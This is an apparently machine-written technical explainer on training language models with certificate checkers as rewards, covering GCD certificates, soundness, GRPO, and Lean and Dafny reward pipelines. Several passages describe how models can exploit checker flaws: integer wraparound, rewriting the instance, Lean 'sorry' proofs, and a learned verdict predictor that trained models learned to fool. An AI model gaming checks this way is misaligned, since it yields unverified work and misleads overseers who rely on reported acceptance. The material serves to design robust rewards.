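# Using certificate checkers as reward functions to train models

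## Certificates, checkers and learning from acceptance

A certificate is evidence that accompanies an answer and lets a simple program, called a checker, confirm the answer without solving the problem again. Computer scientists devised certificates and checkers so that a weak but trusted machine could verify answers from a strong but untrusted one. Machine-learning researchers now use them to train language models, the neural networks that write text one fragment, or token, at a time. The model writes an answer and a certificate for a given problem. The checker accepts or rejects the output, so nobody has to grade it by hand, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make accepted outputs more probable.

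Using a certificate checker as a reward function is one case of training on rewards that a program can compute from the output. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists unit tests for code, exact-match answers in mathematics and overlap thresholds in image segmentation as typical cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds database lookups, wins and losses in games, and proofs in Lean and Isabelle, two systems for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. Passing a good certificate checker proves whatever the checker tests, whereas passing a handful of unit tests is decent evidence that a program works.

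### The greatest common divisor, with its certificate

A model might be asked to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. An *instance* is one problem for the model to solve, here the pair 240 and 46, and the *answer* is 2. If the model gave only the answer, a sceptical user would have to compute the divisor to check it. So the model must also give a *certificate*, here two integers $u$ and $v$ with $240u + 46v = 2$. The values $u = -9$ and $v = 47$ work, since $-2160 + 2162 = 2$.

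For a general instance $(a, b)$ the *checker* reads the answer $g$ and the certificate $(u, v)$, and accepts if $g$ is positive, $g$ divides both $a$ and $b$, and $ua + vb = g$. Three lines show that this suffices:

1. $g$ divides $a$ and $b$, so it is a common divisor.
2. Any common divisor $d$ of $a$ and $b$ divides $ua$ and $vb$, and therefore divides their sum, which is $g$.
3. A divisor of a positive number cannot exceed it, so $d \le g$, and $g$ is the greatest.

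Every condition is needed. Divisibility alone would accept 1, which divides everything, and the equation alone would accept 4, because $240 \cdot (-18) + 46 \cdot 94 = 4$, although 4 does not divide 46. Without the sign condition, $-2$ would pass with $u = 9$ and $v = -47$. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) bases its experiments on this checker but states the rule without the sign condition. The omission is harmless while answers are positive, but the paper's number format puts a plus or minus sign before every integer, so a programmer should include the condition.

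Finding $u$ and $v$ takes more work than checking them, though only slightly more in this example. Euclid's algorithm divides 240 by 46, leaving 10, then 46 by 10, leaving 6, then 10 by 6, leaving 4, then 6 by 4, leaving 2, and finally 4 by 2, leaving 0. Working back through these divisions expresses 2 in terms of 240 and 46. Larger numbers can need many more divisions. By Amit and colleagues' count, the check takes two multiplications, an addition and two remainder operations for any pair.

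For other certificates, the gap in difficulty between finding and checking is far wider. A logical formula with a hundred true-or-false variables is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true, and that assignment is the certificate. The checker substitutes the hundred values and evaluates the formula once, whereas a blind search has $2^{100}$ combinations to consider, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. In Lean, the certificate for a theorem is a formal proof. A small program confirms that each step follows by the rules, but whoever writes the proof has to choose the steps, and there is no limit on how many there might be. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, in which the certificate for a large prime $p$ is the prime factors of $p - 1$. Multiplying the factors together is quick, but finding them from $p$ requires factoring $p - 1$, which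 is hard in general.

In each case the checker examines one candidate, while the producer has to search among all of them. Amit and colleagues require the checker to use less computation than solving the instance would, since otherwise it could solve the instance itself. Checking may be easier than solving for only one of the possible answers. For example, a satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a certificate of unsatisfiability that is always comparably short.

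### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if it accepts no wrong answer, whatever certificate comes with it. It is *complete* if every right answer has at least one certificate that it accepts. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state both conditions in terms of a prover, the party that supplies the evidence. Completeness means that some prover can always get a true claim accepted, and soundness means that no prover can get a false one accepted.

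Soundness covers every string that anyone could submit. A guarantee that covered only typical outputs would be of little use in training, because training searches for strings that the checker accepts and would move away from the typical ones. Completeness requires only that an acceptable certificate exists. The divisor checker is complete because Euclid's algorithm always finds a suitable $u$ and $v$, but a given model may not find them.

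Even a complete checker can reject a correct output. Since $240 \cdot 14 - 46 \cdot 73 = 2$, the pair $(14, -73)$ is as good a certificate as $(-9, 47)$. A checker that accepted only the smallest possible $|u|$ would still be complete, but it would reject $(14, -73)$. Rejecting a correct output is a *false reject*, and accepting a wrong one is a *false accept*.

These definitions come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the self-proving paper, helped found in 1985. In an interactive proof, the checker may question the prover over several rounds and may use random numbers. Soundness then has an error $s$, an upper limit on the probability that any prover gets any wrong answer accepted. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) also allows an error in completeness and requires the two errors to sum to less than one. A certificate is the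 simplest case, with one message from the prover and no questions from the checker.

A checker that uses no randomness has a soundness error of 0 if it rejects every wrong answer, and 1 if there is any wrong answer it accepts, since it will accept that answer every time. Only a randomised checker can have a soundness error in between. For example, a program can test a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong product passes one such test with probability at most one half, and passes twenty independent tests with probability less than one in a million.

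Some researchers train the checker alongside the prover instead of writing it by hand. Anil and colleagues do this, as do Hammond and Adam-Day, whose running example is deciding whether a program does what a description in ordinary language asks. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that turning such a description into a formal specification is impractical, and they conjecture that proof systems will scale best to real machine-learning systems if the checker can learn the protocol. A hand-written checker is indeed limited to tasks that someone can state exactly, but its soundness does not depend on how any training run went. The game theory in Anil and colleagues' paper also favours settling the checker early. In their analysis, when the checker commits to a strategy before the prover does and before either sees the instance, the stable outcomes are exactly the sound and complete protocols, whereas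 when the prover commits first, its best policy is to reveal nothing.

### Acceptance rate and correctness

Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the instances, and let $p_\theta(o \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the output $o$, answer and certificate together, when it reads the instance $x$. Let $V(x, o)$ be 1 if the checker accepts and 0 if it rejects. The *acceptance rate* is

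$$\mathrm{acc}(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; o \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[V(x, o) = 1\big].$$

Amit and colleagues call this quantity Verifiability, and call a model self-proving to degree $\beta$ if its acceptance rate is at least $\beta$. The formula does not use the right answers, so anyone with instances and the checker's code can estimate the rate.

If the checker has soundness error $s$, a model with acceptance rate $\beta$ answers correctly with probability at least $\beta - s$, because accepted outputs with wrong answers make up at most $s$ of all outputs. For example, a 90 percent acceptance rate guarantees at least 89 percent correctness if the soundness error is 1 percent, and at least 90 percent if the checker is perfectly sound.

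The checker guarantees that accepted answers are correct, but it can also reject many correct ones. Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of integers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 fresh pairs. A model that learned to write only the greatest common divisor was right 99.8 percent of the time. A model that also learned to write $u$ and $v$ gave the right divisor 98.8 percent of the time, but the checker accepted only 60.3 percent of its outputs. On roughly 38 percent of instances, therefore, it gave the right divisor with an invalid certificate. The best training method in the paper raised acceptance to 96.0 percent, while correctness was almost unchanged at 98.6 percent. A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot do the task, since the model may only be unable to write a valid certificate.

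The value of $s$ may also be wrong, because it is a worst-case figure that a person proves from the checker's specification, and the program that runs may differ from that specification. If a bug makes the program accept one particular string on every instance, its real soundness error is 1 and the guarantee is empty, even if the model has not yet produced that string. Training that rewards acceptance gives the model many chances to find such exploits.

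### Raising the acceptance rate

A language model assigns every possible output a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from this distribution, scores them with a reward, here $V(x, o)$, and shifts probability towards those that scored well.

The usual way to train a neural network is to compute the gradient of the objective, the direction in parameter space in which the objective rises fastest, and take a small step that way. The checker seems to stand in the way, because it is an ordinary program that returns 0 or 1 and has no slope. A piece of calculus gets round this. Write the acceptance rate as a sum over outputs and differentiate:

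$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{acc}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_o V(x,o)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(o \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_o p_\theta(o \mid x)\,V(x,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid x).$$

The first step uses the fact that the checker's verdict on a fixed output does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. The second uses the rule $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The right-hand side is now an average over outputs that the model itself writes:

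$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{acc}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu,\; o \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[V(x, o)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy-gradient identity. Amit and colleagues prove it for checkers that ask questions over several rounds, and note that it is an instance of a reinforcement-learning method from 1999. In training, the model writes an output for a sampled instance, and the checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker accepts, training adjusts the parameters to make each token of that output a little more probable, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

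Skipping the update when the checker rejects an output saves compute, because the backward pass through the network runs only for accepted outputs. The drawback is that a model whose outputs pass once in ten thousand tries gets one useful update per ten thousand samples, and a model whose outputs never pass learns nothing. Amit and colleagues therefore assume a starting model whose acceptance rate is already well above zero.

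Most current systems refine the procedure by comparing several attempts at the same instance. An *attempt* is one output sampled during training, which papers often call a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the common form of this comparison, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model writes $G$ attempts at one instance, the attempts receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt gets an *advantage*

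$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

which takes the place of $V$ in the update. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out that such a critic is typically as large as the model itself, and the group average makes it unnecessary.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at 240 and 46:

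| Answer | $u$ | $v$ | Checker | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | 47 | accepts | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 14 | −73 | accepts | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | −9 | 46 | rejects: the sum is −44 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −18 | 94 | rejects: 4 does not divide 46 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both one half. The update now also makes rejected attempts less probable. The third attempt has the right answer but an error of one in its certificate, so it gets the same downward push as the fourth, whose answer is wrong. If only the first attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about 1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each, so a rare success moves the model more than a common one.

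Subtracting a typical reward does not bias the update, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the model's own outputs is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to instances on which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, so the update is no longer exactly the gradient of the acceptance rate. If every attempt at an instance gets the same reward, which happens when a task is far too easy or far too hard, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the reward provides no gradient for that instance. GRPO also limits how much one update can improve the objective by changing an output's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

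### Certificates and answer keys

In much of the literature, the reward comes from comparing the model's output with a stored answer. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) defines the reward as a function of the output and a reference answer, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives 1 to an output equivalent to the reference and 0 to anything else. This approach requires a reference answer for every training instance, either worked out beforehand or taken from a trusted source.

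A certificate checker needs no stored answers. A random-number generator can supply unlimited pairs of integers, and the checker can judge the model's output on each. Amit and colleagues' reinforcement-learning algorithm takes only a starting model, a source of instances and the checker's code as input. An answer key would also be awkward for judging certificates, because 240 and 46 have infinitely many valid ones. Adding 23 to $u$ and subtracting 120 from $v$ always gives another.

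The larger difference between a checker and an answer key appears after training, when the checker runs on a new question exactly as it did in training but the key has no entry for it. High average accuracy does not establish that a particular answer is right, so Amit and colleagues propose that the user check each answer and, if the check fails, sample again or look for a better model. If each attempt at her question passes with probability 0.6, independently of the others, five attempts all fail about one time in a hundred. With a randomised checker, every retry is also another chance of a false accept, so $n$ attempts can raise the risk to as much as $n$ times $s$.

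Requiring a certificate makes the model's task harder, as the drop from 98.8 percent correct to 60.3 percent accepted shows. For many questions, people can look up the answer but nobody knows how to write a certificate. An answer key may be the best reward available for those questions.

Both kinds of automatic reward differ from the learned reward models of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a network learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that in the standard version only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A single score therefore cannot mean "correct", whereas an acceptance does not depend on what else the model wrote. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly published training recipe, found that an answer-matching reward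 worked better alone than combined with a reward model's scores on school mathematics problems. The test involved no certificates, so its result applies to them only loosely.

### Verifier feedback and verifiable rewards

Amit and colleagues named their procedure Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback in a paper posted in May 2024, which later appeared at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). *Tulu 3* introduced the now more common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in November 2024. Amit and colleagues describe RLVR as an implementation of their method with one addition, a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

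That lineage is their own account, and others describe it differently. *Tulu 3*, in the section that introduces the name, traces the idea to earlier work in which models learned from their own successful reasoning or from the results of running code. It calls its objective very similar to the one for human feedback, with a function in place of the learned reward model. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) credits *DeepSeekMath* and *Tulu 3* jointly, although the *DeepSeekMath* appendix that sets out GRPO lists a learned reward model as its source of reward.

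The update rule is older than all of these papers, so it cannot settle the matter. The papers differ more in what they require of the checker. Amit and colleagues require a proof that the checker is sound before training starts, and their correctness guarantee depends on it. *Tulu 3* requires only a function that returns a verdict. Half of its 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems with stored answers. The other half were instructions with constraints on the response, each with a small program to test whether the response obeyed them. Those programs need no answer key, but they test only the constraints, so a response can pass and still be useless in every other respect.

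## Writing the checker and the reward function

A reward function for certificates takes the model's text and the instance that the training program chose, and returns a number. It has to find the certificate in the text, parse it, attach it to the instance, run the checker within time and memory limits, and assign a number to the outcome. A soundness proof for the checker covers only the checker's run, so a mistake in any other step can still make the function accept a wrong output or reject a correct one.

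### The divisor checker, line by line

The checker for greatest common divisors takes four lines of Python. The instance is a pair of positive integers `a` and `b`, and `a % g` is the remainder from dividing `a` by `g`.

```python
def check(a, b, g, u, v):
    if g <= 0: return False                  # sign
    if a % g != 0 or b % g != 0: return False  # divisibility
    return u * a + v * b == g                # linear combination
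```

Each test blocks wrong outputs that the others would accept:

| Fault in the checker | Instance | Wrong output that passes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No divisibility test | 240, 46 | g = 46, u = 0, v = 1 | 2 |
| Tests only that g divides a | 240, 46 | g = 240, u = 1, v = 0 | 2 |
| No linear-combination test | 240, 46 | g = 1, any u and v | 2 |
| No sign test | 240, 46 | g = −2, u = 9, v = −47 | 2 |
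| 8-bit arithmetic | 15, 25 | g = 1, u = −17, v = 0 | 5 |

The first three wrong outputs take no arithmetic. A model can copy one of the input numbers and write a 0 and a 1, or write 1 every time, so training would probably find these exploits early. The sign test also prevents a crash. When g, u and v are all 0, the linear combination holds, but Python raises an error when it computes a remainder modulo 0. The function runs the sign test first, so it rejects this output before computing the remainder.

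The last row concerns how computers store numbers. Python integers grow as needed, so the sum above is exact. To make the checker run faster, a programmer might move it to another language or to a graphics processor (GPU), where integers often keep a fixed number of bits and drop the rest. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127 and wraps around, so two numbers that differ by 256 are stored as the same value. For 15 and 25, u = −17 gives −255, which wraps to 1, and the checker accepts 1 as the greatest common divisor. The same fault occurs with 32 bits, where u = −286,331,153 gives −4,294,967,295, which also wraps to 1. Whenever `a` is odd, some u makes the product wrap to 1, so this checker would accept 1 for every such pair.

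Limiting the size of u and v removes the fault. Every pair of positive integers has a certificate in which |u| is at most b and |v| is at most a, so the checker can reject larger values and still be complete. For integers up to 10,000, the range in Amit and colleagues' experiments, the sum then never exceeds 200 million in absolute value, which fits in 32 bits.

A programmer can also test the checker exhaustively on small numbers against a trusted divisor program. All pairs up to 25, with g from −25 to 25 and u and v from −20 to 20, make about 54 million cases. Testing them would expose every fault in the table but not the 32-bit fault, which someone has to find by reasoning about the arithmetic because its smallest examples lie far outside this range.

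### Extracting and parsing the certificate

Models that reason before answering write much more than the certificate, so the reward function needs a rule for finding it. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught a theorem-proving model to put its Lean code between a pair of markers. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) found no extractable code in 217 of 24,576 attempts by a model that was already a competent prover.

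A strict parser accepts one exact format and treats everything else as unparseable. It is easy to specify, and any two programs that implement it will read the same certificate from the same text. But it also causes false rejects. For example, a parser that required Amit and colleagues' number format would reject 47 because it lacks the plus sign in +47. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics training set in which over 38 percent of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. Such checkers look for a known answer and miss it when it appears in an unexpected format, in an equivalent algebraic form, or in the middle of explanatory text. A certificate checker computes with the values it receives, so equivalent forms cause it fewer problems, but unexpected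 formatting can still make its parser fail.

Lenient parsing is safer with certificates than with answer keys, because even if the parser misreads the text, a sound checker accepts the misread certificate only if the answer parsed with it is right. But the model might write 4 in its closing sentence and put a valid certificate for 2 between the markers, so the user would read an answer the checker never tested. And if the parser tries every candidate in the text and rewards the output when any of them passes, the model could list all 1,024 assignments for a formula with ten variables and leave the search to the checker. Parsing only the last marked block, and showing the user the answer from that same block, avoids both problems.

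### Attaching the instance

The checker must take the instance from the training program's records, never from the model's output. If the checker used values of `a` and `b` restated by the model, the model could replace 240 and 46 with 1 and 1 and submit g = 1, u = 1, v = 0, which would pass every test without solving the original problem.

For divisors, checking that the model hasn't changed the problem takes one line of code. This is harder in program verification and formal proof, because the instance and the certificate end up in the same file. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, trains a model on Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that each program meets its contract. The contract states what the program may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its results.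 Tan's reward function inserts the model's code into a template that already contains the contract. The inserted code can still change the file around it, so the function also compares the contract's clauses with the original, ignoring spacing, and searches for commands that switch verification off.

In Lean, the model often writes the whole file, including the theorem. Compiling the file is then too weak a test, because Lean also compiles proofs that contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step, and correct proofs of easier theorems. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service that keeps the intended theorem in a separate file. It rejects a submission if the theorem differs, or if the proof contains `sorry`, relies on any axiom beyond three standard ones, or uses code marked as unsafe. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*,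 used a simpler test that compiles the file and searches for the word `sorry`. They later found incomplete proofs among those it had accepted.

Comparing theorems can produce false rejections. Milikic and colleagues compare the theorem as Lean prints it, and they note that a harmless change to a variable's name can alter the printed form and lead to a rejection. Their function also requires a fixed set of library imports and searches for forbidden words, after masking comments and quoted text so that a comment containing "axiom" doesn't trigger a rejection. This strictness seems worthwhile for a training reward, since the model can learn to leave the theorem unchanged. These comparisons don't help if the intended theorem or contract is too weak.

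### Running the checker within limits

The work of checking a divisor or a satisfying assignment grows with the length of the input, so limiting the length is enough to bound it. But even a short Lean proof can invoke tactics, commands that may search for a long time before they succeed or fail. Training systems therefore stop each check after a fixed time. They also need a memory limit, because otherwise one proof can use up the machine's memory and crash other checks.

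A wall-clock time limit makes the verdict depend on how busy the machine is. Lean can also limit heartbeats, an internal count of work that does not vary with load. Milikic and colleagues used both a clock limit and a limit of 800,000 heartbeats per proof when they labelled proofs for their test set. Using both seems sensible, with the heartbeat limit tight enough to stop most slow proofs and the clock limit there to stop any it misses.

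The checker can crash because the machine or network failed, or because of the output itself. In the first case the output is worth checking again, and AXLE retries such failures automatically. In the second case a retry will fail too. If the retry fails, the safest course is to score the attempt as rejected. Leaving it out of the update would make a crash better for the model than an ordinary rejection, so training would favour outputs that crash the checker.

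Checks should also not affect one another, because a definition left over from one proof could change the verdict on another. AXLE protects both the reward and the server by running each request in its own process, without network access or permission to write files, so nothing a proof defines or breaks carries over to the next.

The checker's software version is part of the reward function too. Milikic and colleagues ran 23,092 proofs from one prover through two versions of Lean, 4.9.0-rc1 and 4.15.0. Both versions gave the same verdict on 98.9 percent of the proofs. Of the 259 verdicts that changed, 247 went from valid to invalid in the newer version. Upgrading in the middle of a run would therefore stop rewarding some proofs that training had just reinforced. A divisor checker doesn't depend on a library, so it barely has this problem.

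### Turning outcomes into numbers

Because GRPO normalises the rewards within each group, a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection produces the same update as 1 and −1, or 10 and 0. Cai and colleagues note that corrections to noisy rewards likewise have no effect if applied before the normalisation. The choice of numbers starts to matter when the reward can take three or more values.

Tan and Milikic and colleagues chose differently. The second column below gives each penalty as an amount below a plain rejection.

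| Outcome | Tan, Dafny | Milikic and colleagues, Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected by the checker | 0.1 if the code compiles, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Malformed output | 0 | −0.1 |
| Text ends improperly | no separate value | −0.15 |
| Timeout | 0.1 if the code compiles | −0.02 |
| Contract changed, or output caught by a filter | 0 | −0.5 |

A format penalty can teach the format before any certificate passes, when a plain 0 or 1 reward gives no signal. Ji and colleagues used a small reward instead, about 0.2 for the right format against 1.0 for the verdict on the proof. The argument against a penalty is that normalisation can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large one.

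Suppose four attempts at an instance end in acceptance, rejection, malformed output and a timeout. With the penalties in the right-hand column, the rewards are 1, 0, −0.1 and −0.02, and the advantages are about 1.73, −0.49, −0.71 and −0.53. Giving every failure a reward of 0 would produce similar advantages, 1.73 for the accepted attempt and −0.58 for the others. If the first attempt had also been rejected, the rewards would be 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.02, and the advantages 0.73, 0.73, −1.70 and 0.24. Training would then reinforce the timeout and both wrong certificates, and each wrong certificate's advantage would be over 40 percent of the one the correct certificate received. This may help while the model is still learning the format, but later it only reinforces the wrong certificates the model already writes on instances it cannot solve.

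Ji and colleagues avoid this by training only on groups in which some attempts pass and some fail. The rule comes from DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Tan states it as keeping groups whose rewards are not all equal. The two versions keep the same groups when rewards are only 0 or 1, but if a malformed output earns less than a rejected one, Tan's version also keeps groups that contain both kinds of failure and no passing attempts.

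Whatever reward each outcome gets, the reward function should log the count of each outcome separately. In Tan's experiment, the average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but that average combined verified programs with programs that only compiled, so it did not show how many were verified.

### Timeouts and other false rejects

False rejects do the least harm when they strike at random. Suppose the checker is sound and every correct output has the same probability q of getting past the parser and the limits. Its expected reward is then q instead of 1, and the policy gradient keeps its direction but shrinks by the factor q. Cai and colleagues derive the general case. If the checker accepts wrong outputs at rate $\rho_0$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho_1$, the expected reward is

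$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0,$$

where $R^*$ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde R$ is the reward that the checker gives. The added constant $\rho_0$ does not change the average gradient, so learning slows but heads the same way.

The derivation assumes that the error rates do not depend on the output, and timeouts break that assumption. A time limit rejects slow proofs, so q varies from one correct proof to another, and training moves the model towards proofs with a high q. Strict format requirements similarly move the model towards certificates written in a form the parser accepts.

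Milikic and colleagues measured how many correct proofs a timeout discards. Of 24,576 attempts, 870 ran out of time. Given 600 seconds each, 797 of these finished, and 463 of those (58.1 percent) were valid. These slow proofs made up roughly 3 percent of all the correct proofs in the batch. They then trained two models from the same starting point, one with a 60-second limit and the other with a 13-second limit. On 488 competition problems, the starting model solved 53.8 percent in a single attempt, the 60-second model 62.4 percent, and the 13-second model 59.8 percent. With 32 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 72.8 percent, and both trained models did worse, at 71.3 and 69.7 percent respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the comparison is better evidence of the direction of the time limit's effect than of its exact size.

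In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used a 15-second limit, close to the shorter of these two, in all their reinforcement-learning runs. Such a limit might suit someone who wants proofs that Lean checks quickly, but it then favors those proofs as well as capping checking time.

The reward for a timeout should depend on how often slow proofs are correct. Milikic and colleagues set a timeout penalty of 0.02, larger than their penalty for rejection, but this makes little sense when more than half of the slow proofs are valid, as they were in their audit. Excluding timed-out attempts from the update avoids penalizing the valid ones, but the model could then avoid the negative update for a wrong proof by making it slow. A reward of zero is a reasonable default, with a time limit long enough that few correct proofs reach it.

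Rechecking a sample of the rejected outputs shows whether the time limit is long enough. Cai and colleagues recheck a random fraction of rejected answers with a small language model, estimate the false-reject rate from the verdicts it reverses, and reweight the updates accordingly. For certificates that time out, rerunning the same checker with a longer limit is better, because a sound checker cannot add false accepts, whereas a language model can.

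### Letting the model call the checker

So far the checker has run once, after the model finished, but the model could also call it while working. In the table of attempts at 240 and 46, one certificate failed because the model wrote 46 where it needed 47. If the checker had returned the sum, −44 instead of 2, the model could have corrected the certificate before submitting it.

Ji and colleagues trained a prover this way. When the model writes Lean code between the markers, the system runs Lean, inserts the result into the text between a second pair of markers, and lets the model continue. Training ignores the inserted tokens, because the model did not write them and would otherwise learn to imitate Lean's messages. Starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, they raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts on a standard test set by 2.0 percentage points, to 78.2 percent. Starting from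 another model, they raised it by 3.2 points. Part of the gain may come from extra checks, because one of their attempts may contain several checked proofs, while an attempt by either starting model contains one.

Lean's error messages may matter less than its checks. Bodla and Yang built a search procedure around a frozen prover and never showed the prover those messages. The procedure guides its search by the proportion of proofs that compile and by a language model's score for each proposed subgoal. It solved 87.1 percent of the same kind of competition problems with 256 attempts per problem. A system that does show the errors reached 86.2 percent with 260 attempts when Bodla and Yang ran it with the same prover. The two systems also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages.

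With a randomised checker, each extra call increases the risk of a false accept, as a user's retries do. If the checker has a bug, a model that can query it will find the bug faster. Extra calls also multiply the load on the checker, which is trivial for divisors but often limits training speed for Lean.

### Checking Lean proofs at training scale

Lean has to load Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, before it can check a proof, and starting a new process for each proof repeats this step. *Kimina Lean Server* (dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source server that avoids the repetition by keeping a pool of Lean processes running. It splits each file into a header, which lists the imports, and a body, which contains the proof. If a process has already loaded the same header, the server sends it only the body. When the pool is full, the server replaces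 the process that has gone unused the longest. On 9,419 proofs and 64 processor cores, this reuse cut the total time from 15 minutes 28 seconds to 7 minutes 56 seconds, which is about 0.05 seconds per proof. The server checked proofs during the training of the Kimina-Prover models.

A Lean process uses at most one core, so the server runs one process per core. Going from 8 to 32 cores made the server 3.7 times as fast, but going from 32 to 64 made it only 1.5 times as fast. Memory also limits how many processes can run, because each one holds its own session. The test machine had 540 gigabytes of memory.

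The benchmark is also easier than training, because all 9,419 of its proofs were complete and valid. In Milikic and colleagues' runs, a pool of 64 Lean processes that reused loaded libraries took about 420 seconds to score 1,024 proofs from the model. That was 40 percent of a 1,050-second training step, and the GPUs were idle for much of that time. The pool took 0.41 seconds per proof, eight times what the server's developers reported. Differences in hardware and settings account for part of the gap. When Milikic and colleagues ran Kimina Lean Server on 10,000 proofs from the dataset behind its benchmark, it took 0.164 seconds per proof and their own pool took 0.179. The rest of the gap probably comes from the proofs themselves, since a model in training writes many that are slow to check or never finish.

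Adding more processes may not speed up checking. Milikic and colleagues gained 15 percent in throughput by going from 32 processes to 64, but less than 1 percent by going from 64 to 96. They attribute this to the slowest checks, which hold up the whole batch. But each check is limited to 60 seconds, so a few slow ones cannot explain a 420-second wait. Their processors may have had no free cores left. Larger projects use more cores. Milikic and colleagues cite 640 for Kimina-Prover's training and thousands for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which ran Lean inside a search.

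Running each request in its own process slows checking only slightly. Xin and colleagues ran 5,000 proofs on the same 8-processor machine through AXLE, which isolates requests this way, and through Kimina Lean Server, which does not. AXLE handled 2.09 proofs per second and Kimina 2.13, and their verdicts agreed on every proof. Starting Lean afresh each time was about half as fast.

A neural network that predicts Lean's verdict is faster still. Milikic and colleagues trained several, ran them alongside Lean, and used their predictions for every proof that Lean had not finished after about 90 seconds. This cut the training step from 1,050 to 720 seconds, and the resulting model solved 62.2 percent of the competition problems in one attempt, compared with 62.4 percent with Lean alone. But a predictor has no soundness guarantee, and the models being trained learned to exploit its errors. The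 best predictor accepted 17.8 percent of invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9 percent at step 250, even though Lean supplied about 43 percent of the verdicts. The smallest predictor accepted 99.6 percent of invalid proofs by step 250, and the model trained with it solved only 48.4 percent of the problems after one pass through the training data, fewer than before training began.

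## Getting the first accepted certificates

A model that has never written an accepted certificate gets the same reward for everything it writes, so training can't favor one output over another. Random guessing rarely produces the first accepted certificate. With 240 and 46 again, suppose the model already has the answer 2 but guesses $u$ between −46 and 46 and $v$ between −240 and 240, ranges that always contain a certificate. Only four of the 44,733 possible pairs are valid, so about one guess in 11,000 passes. For two numbers near 10,000 with no common factor, and ranges chosen the same way, about one guess in 200 million passes.

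### Groups that give no update

Suppose the checker accepts each attempt at an instance with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then all $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and all pass with probability $p^G$. In both cases the rewards are equal, so GRPO makes no update. With eight attempts per instance, the percentages are:

| $p$ | All eight fail | All eight pass | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
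| 0.001 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 83.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 99.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 7.7 |

Only groups with both passing and failing attempts change the model. If each attempt passes with probability $p = 0.001$, a group needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one pass. Groups in which every attempt passes don't change the model either, but at $p = 0.99$ it has little left to learn from the instance, so these groups mostly waste computing time.

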